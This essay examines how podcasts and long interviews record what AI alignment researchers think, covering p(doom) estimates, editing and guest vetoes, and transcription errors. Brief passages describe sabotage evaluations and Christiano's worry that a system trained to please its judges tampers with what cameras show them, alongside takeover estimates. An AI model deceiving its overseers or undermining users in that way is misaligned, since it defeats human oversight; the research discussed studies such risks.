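# Podcasts and long interviews as sources for what AI alignment researchers think

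## Which interviews the field relies on and how they came to matter

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Researchers who work on it disagree, often widely, about how dangerous advanced AI will be and how soon it will arrive. Outsiders learn about these disagreements largely from recorded interviews that last from about one hour to several. Hosts usually publish the interviews as audio or video with a transcript, and journalists and other researchers quote from them.

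On 21 August 2025 David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that he put the chance of "doom" at something like 70 to 80 per cent. Duvenaud is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. That conversation is the only source for the range. Such an estimate is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. The term has no agreed definition, time frame or conditions, so each speaker has to supply them. Duvenaud meant a world in which, by 2100, almost everything he values is gone. People might still exist in some sense, for example as poor software copies of themselves that nobody ever runs.

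Wiblin then asked Duvenaud to suppose that a busy future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if Duvenaud saw no beauty in what they were doing. Duvenaud's answer dropped by at least 60 percentage points, to 5 or 10 per cent, which was his chance that some stable ruling power ends up with mostly wrong values. He still expected competition to replace humanity with something fitter, and had changed only his judgement of whether that outcome was bad.

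A summary that Wiblin's organisation printed above extracts from the interview loses the qualification. It gives the 70 to 80 per cent, omits the 5 to 10, and turns almost everything Duvenaud values into "much of what humanity values". Four months before that recording, another host, Shapira (2025), had published an interview with Duvenaud of a little over two hours under the title *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)*. Duvenaud may have grown less worried between April and August, had a different definition in mind, or rounded differently while talking, but readers can't tell which from the title.

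The recording is strong evidence of what Duvenaud thought that day but much weaker evidence about the year 2100. Anyone can check who gave the figure, when, and in answer to what question. (Wiblin had asked him to break down the risk between a sudden loss of human power and a gradual one, and Duvenaud replied with a definition and a single total.) Duvenaud gave reasons, chiefly that every animal so far has had to evolve into something alien to itself or die, but he gave no calculation, and no referee examined the argument.

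### Why so much of the record is spoken

Readers can usually learn what a leading researcher in an older science thinks from review articles, textbooks and published exchanges with critics. Alignment has fewer of these because the field is young and its researchers have put much of their work outside journals, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in newsletters and in companies' own reports.

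Many leading alignment researchers work for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to limit what their staff publish. These limits still apply in interviews, but listeners can sometimes tell which topics they cover. In November 2025, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever why people learn from so much less data than AI models do, and how training would have to change to match them. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, indicated that he believes a solution exists but did not describe it. He said that he had many opinions on the question, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and this was one of them.

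The same conversation shows why a forecast from an interview should be reported with the speaker's definitions. Hosts often ask for a timeline, a forecast of when AGI or another stated level of AI capability will arrive. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but speakers differ on exactly what qualifies, so two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may be forecasting different capabilities. Sutskever told Patel that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as a program that can only play chess, and that it overshot the target. On his reading, a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. Patel contrasted this with a definition he attributed to OpenAI, a system that can already do every job a human can.

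### What the hosts want from a guest

Duvenaud has appeared on four of the main shows, which makes them easy to compare.

The most technical is AXRP, the AI X-risk (existential risk) Research Podcast. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020 while he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group in Berkeley, and his first three guests all came from that group, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). Filan takes researchers through their own papers, has them defend the work, and tries to establish why they wrote it and how it might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. He publishes a transcript of every episode. By mid-2026 he had reached episode 49, and his guests had included the prominent alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Rohin Shah, as well as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who appeared twice. Duvenaud's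 episode covered life after AGI and sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could covertly undermine the people using it. The format is useful for learning what a paper's author meant, but less so for finding a headline number.

Wiblin and his colleagues have covered a wider range of subjects on the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large positive effect on the world, and its podcast began as in-depth conversations about pressing problems of every kind and how listeners might work on them. Play Podcasts, a third-party directory, lists 338 episodes since 2017, with a median length of two hours and twenty minutes. By November 2026, almost every new episode concerned AI. The hosts question guests' positions as well as their ideas. When Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic came on in 2025, the episode included a chapter on whether his financial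 stake in the company had biased him; his wife is a co-founder and its president. The interview with Duvenaud starts from the assumption that alignment has succeeded and AIs faithfully follow instructions, and Wiblin presses him to explain how humanity could still lose control.

The 80,000 Hours feed also includes items that aren't interviews. Recent ones include scripted explainers by the hosts, a crosspost from another show and an edited set of lectures by Christiano. According to the notes published with the lectures, he thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover (an outcome in which AI systems gain control of civilisation against human wishes) would be something like a coin flip. Citing this estimate as an interview answer would be inaccurate, because Christiano was speaking from a prepared text or something close to it, not responding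 to a host who had asked him for a number.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, also publishes long interviews for an interested public. Its *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025) covers much of the same ground as Wiblin's episode, with more on how property rights might erode and why alignment itself, in the words of the episode notes, "may become unpopular". The guests are sometimes the institute's own people, and listeners can expect sympathetic questions in those episodes. Two of its co-founders, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, each had an episode in the autumn of 2026.

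Patel's audience did not come specifically for alignment. Of the seven episodes in Web Directions' *Dwarkesh Podcast* listing for September and October 2026, three deal with AI agents or AI that improves itself, one with computer chips, and three with history and political power. In *AMA*, an episode where he answers listeners' questions, Patel says his most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a scholar little known to the public before he interviewed her, followed by a geneticist who studies ancient DNA. He also credits YouTube Shorts, clips of about a minute, with at least half of the show's growth. Many people therefore first see an alignment researcher from his show in a short clip of a two-hour interview.

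Lex Fridman's show is larger still, with close to five million YouTube subscribers and nearly a billion total views, according to a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review. Those totals include interviews with politicians, businessmen and scientists of all sorts, so they don't measure public interest in alignment. Fridman tends to ask personal questions. The profile describes him asking Elon Musk about his inner life at the end of their fourth interview and following up with "How are you doing?"

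On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira argues with his guests. He has described the show as "one big debate" about whether superintelligent AI will turn out well, and his stated mission is to raise awareness of imminent extinction from AGI. He is open about his side, and the notes to the Duvenaud episode mention that he belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer organisation. Asking for a p(doom) is a fixed part of the programme, with its own name and a joking trademark sign. In a 2026 episode with the political streamer Destiny, Shapira asked for the figure three minutes in and again near the end, after an hour of argument, to see whether it had changed. With Duvenaud the segment runs for about twelve minutes, and a reader who sees only the 85 per cent in the episode's title misses that discussion.

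### From written questions to a mass audience

The format began in writing in 2011, when a LessWrong member sent AI researchers questions about risk and posted their replies, including those of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, published conversations with several researchers, including Shah, on why they were fairly optimistic. Later interviews used methods from social science. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) has four sections of questions on perceptions of AI, starting with what Gates called a "softball section" on why Duvenaud does his work. The transcript labels Duvenaud "Interviewee" and replaces his specialism with a vague phrase in square brackets, although the title now names him. All of these interviews were for a small readership that already knew the vocabulary.

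That changed in 2023. In February the alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency show most of whose listeners were new to the subject. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn about AI in public. Researchers' estimates of the risk took longer to reach the wider public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a written post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". It drew more than 110 million views, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange estimates of a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recounts. Researchers had been giving such estimates for many years, but most of Coxon's new readers had presumably never heard the conversations in which they explained what their percentages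 meant.

### Who uses the interviews, and whom they brought in

There is some evidence that interviews belong to the field's canon, the works its members are expected to know and cite as reference points. In the summer of 2022, Filan ran a survey on alignment resources and asked other people to promote it so that respondents would not guess that AXRP's host was running it. Respondents selected every resource they had spent more than thirty minutes on and rated its usefulness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Ninety-nine people gave usable ratings. Filan multiplied each resource's average rating by the number of people who rated it, which gave the 80,000 Hours Podcast a score of 167 and *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book making the case for worrying about advanced AI, a score of 166. Both averaged 2.6, which implies that about 64 respondents rated each. AXRP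 had the same average, but only about 23 respondents rated it.

Professionals recommend different shows to colleagues than to newcomers. Filan also asked how likely respondents were to recommend each resource, on a scale where 3 means a 60 to 80 per cent chance. People paid to do technical alignment research gave AXRP 3.3 for recommending it to a colleague, behind only face-to-face conversation with researchers, at 3.7. For recommending to a newcomer, they gave AXRP 1.9 and the 80,000 Hours Podcast 3.1. Only 30 respondents said they were paid for such work, and the survey predates the boom of 2023, so small gaps in the scores mean little, but the gap between AXRP's two scores is not small. Some hosts now select episodes for their listeners. 80,000 Hours launched a separate feed of its ten best AI episodes in November 2026 and offers to send them to subscribers one a week, like a course.

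It is harder to say how many people podcasts brought into alignment, because the better survey evidence covers a neighbouring group, effective altruism. This movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, has supplied alignment with many researchers and much of its funding. In a 2024 survey of the movement, respondents could choose one answer for where they first heard of it. 80,000 Hours came second at 15.8 per cent, just behind personal contacts at 17.9, but that option covers the organisation's website and career advice as well as its podcast. Another 136 people chose a separate "Podcast" option, and about half of them named *Making Sense*, a general-interest show by the writer Sam Harris. Listeners to Wiblin's show may well have chosen "80,000 Hours" instead, so the podcast figure probably leaves out many people who found the movement through his interviews.

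Respondents also chose which factors had been important for getting involved, this time with no limit on the number of choices. Some 59 per cent chose 80,000 Hours, while 22 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women chose podcasts in general. 80,000 Hours leads by this much partly because it had sent almost a fifth of respondents to the survey. Without them, its share falls to 53 per cent, which is still the highest.

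## How an interview is made, from the choice of guest to the published transcript

Interviews can be heavily edited, although readers tend to trust them because they seem less revised than papers. The 80,000 Hours Podcast, for example, has sometimes cut ten to fourteen hours of recording down to a two-hour episode, reordering the sections and removing anything the guest had come to regret.

The fullest account of how such a show works comes from 80,000 Hours. About four years after its podcast launched in 2017, two Georgetown University students interviewed Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, about their methods. Parts of the account are now out of date. Harris hoped that AI would never take up 80 per cent of a year's episodes, but it has since taken up more than that. Zershaaneh, who joined later as a host, has written that the show has "fully embraced" video, where cuts are harder to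 hide than in audio.

### Choosing the guest

Harris told the students that choosing the guest matters more than anything else, because an editor can shorten a weak section but can't save an episode with the wrong person in it. He suggested using twenty minutes of a two-hour booking for a test call, then ruthlessly turning down people who are very bright but explain things badly. Interviews therefore lean towards researchers who talk well, a skill with no obvious connection to being right about AI.

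Patel chooses guests by asking whether he would enjoy the one to two weeks he spends reading their work, and he turns down most of the influential people who ask to come on. In a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that so much preparation makes him cautious, because an obscure scholar might become his next star or might "wilt under the camera", and an episode too poor to air wastes a couple of weeks. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dan Kokotov* episode, Fridman promised never to take money for bringing a guest on and said he invites people he is curious about or whose creations he loves. Filan keeps AXRP for researchers discussing their own work. He started a second show for everyone else, which he introduced in AXRP's *New podcast the Filan Cabinet* (2022), and its first guest had run for Congress.

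These ways of choosing guests make sense for a show but don't produce a representative sample. A host's curiosity also affects which opinions are heard. Wiblin, an economist by training who is fairly positive about markets, told the students he wished he had found more guests who could argue against markets. He had trouble because he didn't find the arguments very persuasive himself. The same could easily happen with arguments about AI, and at least one listener thinks it has. In a comment on *Changes to the 80k podcast*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the listener asked for guests whose views on AGI differ from those of most past guests. Audience feedback may not correct this bias. The show sends volunteers a form after each episode and uses their answers to help decide whom to interview, according to *Join an advisory group reacting to 80,000 Hours Podcast*, but the volunteers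 are regular listeners, who presumably like the guests it already has.

Wiblin also avoided two kinds of guest. He thought politicians were too well trained in evasion, and that people with power inside large organisations had too many stakeholders to keep happy. He thought anything interesting the second group said would put their jobs at risk, so they would have to cut it afterwards. His plan for them was "We'll get them when they resign". That plan is hard to follow on a show about AI, and the podcast has since interviewed people while they worked at AI companies, including Karnofsky.

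The difficulty Wiblin described remains even when the host accepts it. An employee who gives a high estimate of the risk may embarrass their employer, while one who gives a low estimate helps a company in which they may own shares. But companies that market themselves as careful benefit somewhat from staff who sound worried. It is hard to say whether these incentives raise or lower the published estimates overall. Guests from outside the companies have interests too. Wiblin suspects that some people write books largely to get invited onto podcasts.

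### What happens when someone draws a sample

Vael Gates, whose 2022 interview with Duvenaud was one of the early written-up conversations, chose interviewees differently. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and chose the other five on recommendation.

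*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which accompanied the first eleven transcripts, describes the protocol. Gates wrote to researchers without an introduction, paid them, and talked to each for 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. The interviews were semi-structured: Gates worked from a list of questions but could skip some or ask follow-ups. Across the full set of interviews, 83 people agreed to let Gates share their transcripts without their names.

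Gates described AGI to them as a system with perhaps the cognitive ability to replace all current human jobs, including a chief executive's or a scientist's, and asked if and when it would happen. Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that it would. Of those, 32 per cent gave a date within 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, 18 per cent said longer, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100 because some people gave several answers. Gates then presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted it at some point, and 40 raised objections without ever accepting it. A common objection was that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building the systems.

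Only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Among those who answered the question about AGI, just two gave long-term AI safety as their area of work, and both expected AGI within 50 years. Nearly every guest on AXRP would fall into the long-term safety category. Someone who learned about AI researchers only from podcasts would mistake a small part of the profession for the whole.

The Gates interviews also have weaknesses. Gates sometimes skipped questions when a participant seemed uninterested, and one person, who knew whose answers they were reading, sorted most of the replies into categories without a systematic second check. People who accept a paid invitation from a stranger may also differ from those who ignore it, and 38 of the 97 participants were still doctoral students. Gates argued a case as well as recording opinions, and five or six months later 51 per cent of participants said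 the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The answers are very old as forecasts, because Gates finished the interviews more than half a year before ChatGPT came out. Anonymity let people speak without worrying about an employer, but it also means readers can't ask a speaker what an answer meant or find out whether they have changed their mind.

### Questions and recording

Wiblin and Harris typically brought far more material to a recording than they needed, and sometimes left five to ten pages of questions unused. Guests could read the questions in advance and strike out any they disliked. Wiblin and Harris apparently did the same when they were guests themselves, since one of the students remarked on air that a question about consciousness had disappeared from his list, then asked it anyway. A topic may be missing from a transcript because the guest didn't want to discuss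 it or because the host never thought of it.

Hosts also get questions from other people. Patel told Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two Anthropic researchers who are friends of his, that everything the podcast produces comes from them and a few others who give him ideas in a group chat and in person. He was being generous to friends, but he does put their suggestions to other guests, so a question to the head of one AI company may have come from staff at another.

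Once the recording begins, Wiblin and Harris try to keep guests away from their notes. Wiblin found that guests sound as if they are lecturing when they can see text, and become fluent and far more engaging when they look away from it. This makes the interview better to listen to, but guests then quote figures from memory, including figures from their own papers. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mission*, Patel complains that nobody could answer some of his favourite questions on the spot, because they call for hours or days of calculation across several fields. The chance that AI destroys civilisation seems to be one of these questions, and hosts ask it often. Harris noticed that guests who ought to pass on a question often answer anyway because they feel obliged to say something.

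Listeners can also easily mistake a host's silence for agreement. Wiblin found that guests usually repeated the same point when he contradicted them, so he settled on objecting once, letting the guest reply, and moving on. He knows that some listeners then assume he agreed.

### Cutting, reordering and the guest's veto

At 80,000 Hours, an audio engineer first took out filler words and false starts. Harris then made the editorial cuts. He dropped questions that led nowhere, including those the guest had answered with something like "I don't really have a good answer for that". He moved the most engaging part to the front, even if it came from the third hour, and disliked it when speakers referred to something they had said earlier, because that made the pieces harder to rearrange. Some guests needed little editing. The writer Cal Newport talked for about two hours, and Harris published nearly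 all of it. Others recorded over several sessions and redid whole passages, and Harris was proud that listeners had never complained of hearing the joins.

Cutting a guest's non-answers does more to obscure what researchers believe than cutting the "ums", because an editor who removes a non-answer for being dull also removes evidence that an expert has no view. Cutting false starts can lose information too. A guest who says "twenty, no, maybe ten per cent" shows how loosely they hold the number, and a tidy "maybe ten per cent" hides that. Reordering can mislead when the argument depends on sequence. Shapira's before-and-after p(doom) question, for example, makes sense only if the recording stays in order.

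Next the guest saw the transcript and could remove anything. "We never, ever use anything that the guests wouldn't want us to use," Harris said. Wiblin argued that guests who know they can take a remark back later don't have to weigh each phrase while speaking, and may find on reading the transcript that the risky remark was fine after all. Without a veto, he thinks, guests protect themselves in advance, and listeners lose more than they would through cuts. Harris added that guests with no veto will always be too cautious, since a bad remark can be a disaster and a good one makes the interview only slightly better.

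They may well be right, but outsiders can't check, because the evidence would be in the deleted passages. When speakers can veto passages, the statements left in are ones they were still willing to stand behind after seeing them in print. Those statements are a better guide to the speakers' considered public positions than unguarded remarks would be, but a worse guide to what they would say in private, especially on subjects where an employer might object.

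AXRP's practice is less clear because it has no stated editing policy. In *About*, Filan credits a succession of audio editors and, since August 2022, someone who helps with transcription, but he gives no rule on cuts and doesn't say whether guests see the text before publication. Patel has written much more about how he prepares than about how he edits. 80,000 Hours does revise its interviews, and AI Impacts edited the transcripts of its 2019 conversations.

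### The Branwen re-enactment

One well-known episode, with the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, contains no recording of its guest. Branwen was early to argue that AI would improve mainly through more computing power and data. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recounts that he talked to Patel in person for several hours in August 2024, on condition that Patel publish only text. The two prepared a transcript of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions, trimming padding and adding links.

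Patel also wanted a video, because hardly any of his viewers read transcripts. After failed attempts with voice actors and synthetic speech, he re-enacted the conversation with a friend, Chris Painter, who spoke Gwern's part and was replaced on screen with an animated figure. Patel tells the audience at the start, "This isn't his voice. This isn't his face. But these are his words." Some viewers still mistook Painter's voice for an AI's and complained that it sounded robotic.

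Painter speaks Branwen's edited words in the video, so a pause before a forecast, a laugh, or a stress on "probably" is no evidence of how confident Branwen was. Patel and Branwen describe the arrangement slightly differently. Patel says in his introduction that he proposed the voice-over and Branwen agreed because it amused him. Branwen says that they had agreed on text alone and that Patel raised the video later. Branwen thought the re-enactment hilarious but wasn't sure it was a good idea.

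Branwen keeps his own copy of the transcript and continues to add to it. After an answer about whether intelligence is anything more than a search through many small programs, he inserts a paragraph in square brackets that begins "An example I'd give now" and compares old and new computer chips. In another bracketed note, he says the argument should make the success of ever smaller language models less surprising. These marked additions help explain what he meant, but he didn't say them in August 2024. Anyone who copies the passage without the brackets will mistakenly credit him with foresight.

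The appearance ended with an appeal for donations. Branwen reports that he received a six-figure sum over the next few years, along with many offers of housing, which sped up his move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Turning speech into text

A good transcript takes a lot of work. Filan once released a long interview on his second show without one, estimating that it would cost him about $270 and take two to four hours of his time. A LessWrong user who made a transcript anyway started with the output of a speech-recognition program, went through the whole recording by hand, and then edited the text again because the filler words made it hard to read. By then the transcriber was trying to preserve the speakers' meaning rather than their exact words.

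Many transcripts are checked much less carefully, and names are especially prone to error. A machine transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree* episode introduces the guest, a former poker champion, as "Liv Burry". The podcast app Metacast's version of Dwarkesh Podcast's *AMA ft. Sholto & Trenton* has "Sholta Douglas" and gives the title of Patel's book as "A Scaling Era" instead of "The Scaling Era". Official transcripts contain errors too. In the one on Patel's own site, someone named "Goren" discusses why general intelligence evolved. This is almost certainly Gwern, whose name appears correctly a few minutes later, and a reader searching for his name would miss the passage. Patel also appears to explain Sarah Paine's popularity by saying that he has "electric chairs with her", where he presumably mentioned a lecture series.

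Transcription errors are most dangerous when the sentence still makes sense, because someone may quote it without noticing the mistake. "I can see that happening" and "I can't see that happening" differ by one faint consonant, and both are plausible sentences. The usual measure of accuracy, the word error rate, counts the words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words in a correct transcript. It gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the", so a transcript can be 99 per cent accurate by this measure and still reverse a speaker's position.

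Speaker labels can also be wrong. Software guesses who is talking from the voices, and it does worst when people interrupt each other or speak only a word or two. Metacast's version of the AMA has no labels. Its opening lines are "You guys do some AI stuff, right? Yeah, dabble. They're researchers at Anthropic", which the official transcript attributes to three people. In an interview about risk, a host may say "so you'd put it at fifty per cent?" and the guest may answer "well, yeah, roughly, but...". A labelling error there would attribute the host's figure to the guest.

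Programs can also invent passages, an error that researchers call hallucination. The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, nearly 40 hours in all. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest formed a control group. The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice in spring 2023, then checked by hand the clips where the two results differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl on the first run and one about dipping sticks in egg wash on the second.

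The researchers found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. The rate was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the control group. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38 per cent contained something the researchers judged harmful, such as violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or false signs of authority like thanks to viewers and links to websites. Inventions were more likely in clips with a larger share of silence or background noise. Whisper predicts each piece of text from both the sound and the text it has already produced, so when the sound contains little information, it can produce words that are likely to follow the earlier text but were never spoken.

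At the control group's rate, the transcript of a two-hour podcast cut into clips of the same length would contain about eleven invented passages. The real number is probably lower, since professional guests use good microphones and editors cut the silences. OpenAI also improved the program. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 bad clips in December 2023, it invented text in only 12 of them, though they also found one new case in a random check of 250 other clips. Their earlier figures are therefore out of date, and they were probably too low even for spring 2023, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

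Later tests contradict the researchers' conclusion that hallucination is a problem specific to OpenAI. Speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller firms invented nothing on the 187 clips, but the researchers had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison was biased against Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer programs on noise recordings that should have produced no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the files, and a third program did so for 29.3 per cent. The paper's own model did so for 4.5 per cent.

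Whisper still often invents text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled the most common of these inventions into a list that other programs can use as a filter. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that research found that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3 per cent of recordings without speech, often fillers or phrases typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88 per cent for the same version on a different test set, and cut it to 27.33 per cent by adjusting the program's internal signals as it ran. The gap between the 40.3 and 86.88 per cent results suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice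 of recordings. Neither result measures how often Whisper invents text while a guest is talking, and both are most relevant to music, applause and long pauses.

These faults will persist for a while. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that people still use Whisper, and that developers have trained other recognisers on its output, which can pass on its defects. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that human reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions, and a producer who sat through the interview will surely notice an invented passage on an unrelated subject, such as a recipe. But a journalist or program that takes an automatic transcript straight from a video site gets text that nobody has checked, and even a careful reviewer may overlook a missing "not".

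### Release

Weeks or months can pass before listeners hear an interview. 80,000 Hours liked episodes that would still be interesting in one to five years and was wary of topical ones, though it made an exception for the COVID pandemic and released several quickly. Recording can also be delayed. Harris wanted an episode on the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, but the researchers he approached asked for about another year to develop their work. Some interviews never come out as episodes. Patel released two only in his book, including one with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

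Delay matters most for timelines, because a forecast may rest on models that are out of date by the time it is published. Patel released the Branwen interview in November 2024, about three months after the conversation. In between, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and a listener could easily have assumed that Branwen's views took it into account. Clips from the video circulated on Twitter again in mid-2026, when his answers were nearly two years old, and Branwen noticed that most of the comments were extremely negative.

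## What conversation puts on record that papers leave out

Interviews need careful reading because of cuts, vetoes and mishearings, but papers leave things out too. In 1961 a group of American physicists and historians set up a project to interview the surviving founders of quantum physics. The physicist John Wheeler, who chaired its committee, explained why in the American Philosophical Society's *Preface* to the resulting catalogue. He wrote that papers had become so impersonal that they seldom showed how an idea had started, and that scientists wrote fewer revealing letters because they now settled things by telephone or at conferences. He thought historians of the years after 1915 might have less to work with than historians of any other period since 1700.

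Alignment researchers also post half-finished arguments on forums, so an interview should be compared with everything the guest had already written, not just their papers. By that comparison, interviews contain less new material than listeners might assume. They often add the reasoning around a result, such as why the researcher pursued it and what would make them stop working on it.

### Why a researcher does the work

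Christiano is best known for helping develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a system's outputs or actions and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that popularized the method, reports experiments with Atari games and simulated robots. It mentions concern about misaligned AI only briefly in its introduction. A reader could easily take the method for a convenient way to train a machine when nobody can write down its goal.

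By the time Filan interviewed him in 2021, Christiano had left OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team, for the Alignment Research Center. He told Filan he thought of RLHF as "the most basic thing you can do", because it rests on one explicit assumption, that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. He didn't think it was the best method available, and he was more worried about what happens when the assumption fails. If an AI wrote two drafts of an infrastructure bill, even a thousand readers might not know which would serve the country better. It may also be easier for a system trained to please its judges to control what they see than to do what they want. He pictured an AI that sets up a nice little village in front of a camera while everything out of shot is terrible.

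Christiano later gave much the same justification in writing, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but by then he was also answering critics who thought that RLHF had sped up commercial AI development. Filan hadn't asked about that, and few people would have before ChatGPT. The post is more complete, but the interview is better evidence of how Christiano saw the work before he had to respond to that criticism.

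Filan also asked Christiano how he does research. Christiano starts by trying to "dream up some situation in which your AI would try and kill everyone" despite every existing safeguard. The story usually consists of a few lines of code that a neural network might be running, a simple imaginary world, and an assumption about what training tends to find. In one story, the network searches for actions that will put smiling faces on camera, and the easiest way to do that is to kill everyone and put smiles in front of the lens. He then looks for a training objective that would have produced a harmless program in that story, and then for a new story in which that objective fails. The stories don't have to be likely, because he expects simple cases, even far-fetched ones, to help him find a simple algorithm that never tries to kill anyone, if one exists.

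Christiano had already described the routine that March in a blog post, *My Research Methodology*. The "big write up" he promised Filan for early 2022 came out in December 2021 as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a long report with two colleagues. The report replaces the village with a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras that an AI could tamper with. It presents the search for stories as a contest between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a way it could fail. The written version is tidier and far more detailed than his spoken explanations.

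Near the end of the interview, Filan asked Christiano which uncertainties would change what he worked on, a question that a technical report has less room for. Christiano named three. He didn't know whether his theoretical work would succeed, but he expected to know by the end of 2022 and was prepared to wind it down. He thought existing methods might be good enough in the hands of a competent team that cared, in which case he should perhaps help people apply them instead of inventing new ones. He also wasn't sure how bad it would be for AIs to take over from humans, a question few papers about training neural networks discuss. He guessed that such a future would be about half as good as one in which humans decide what happens, and if someone convinced him that it was much better than that, he would eventually move to other risks.

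Parts of the conversation come close to tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners rely on without writing it down. Filan asked whether researchers should begin by working out basic concepts, such as what an agent is, as some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe. Christiano prefers to work on a concrete problem until he can see exactly where he needs the concept. Then he reads what other people have written about it and goes straight back to the problem. Reading takes little effort, so he does it whenever he has even a slight reason to. A student could pick up that habit by sharing an office with him. An interview is a fair substitute, though it captures only what Christiano can put into words and believes about himself.

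### Ben Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Interviews can also publicize criticism that people have so far shared mostly in private. Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, when Howie Lempel interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the conversation as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that July, about a year after recording it.

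The classic arguments about AI risk, in *Superintelligence* and related writing, often assume what Garfinkel and Lempel called a "brain in a box", a single system that goes from unremarkable to far beyond human ability before the world around it has changed much. Garfinkel thought a smoother path more plausible, with powerful but narrow systems slowly becoming more general, which would leave people better prepared. He also doubted how much anyone could steer so large a change from a distance, just as it is hard to see what someone living long before farming could have done to make it turn out better. One listener replied that the comparison works only if AI develops slowly, since whoever shapes a system that suddenly outclasses everyone else would have an enormous influence on the future.

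Garfinkel still ranked AI safety among the best things to work on, but he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. The 80,000 Hours show notes report his view that the classic arguments had received "insufficient scrutiny" given the money and careers that depended on them. Listeners may have found this striking because 80,000 Hours had promoted those careers.

Garfinkel invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that one of his slides implied nobody had noticed the problems until recently, and linked to four earlier posts and comments as evidence. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant that. In the episode, he had mentioned Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who wrote good critiques more than a decade earlier. He also thought that a 2018 post by Christiano,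 arguing against a sudden jump in AI capabilities, had changed many people's minds. He saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

Garfinkel (2018) had already made part of the case in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a conference talk with a published transcript, where he argued for measured scepticism about the importance of AI risk. Most of the points were in print by 2020, but scattered over fifteen years of posts, talks and comments. The interview collected them into two and a half hours of continuous argument on a show that much of the movement already followed.

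In the same forum thread, a commenter who knew Garfinkel's institute well described how such views spread before anyone recorded them. The commenter recalled that by the summer of 2017, staff at key organisations were already telling each other that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". Christiano's post came out the following February. The commenter also remembered people analysing at length some brief, cryptic remark they had heard third-hand from a supposed authority. For a while people were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though nobody around the commenter seemed sure who these people were or how short the timelines were.

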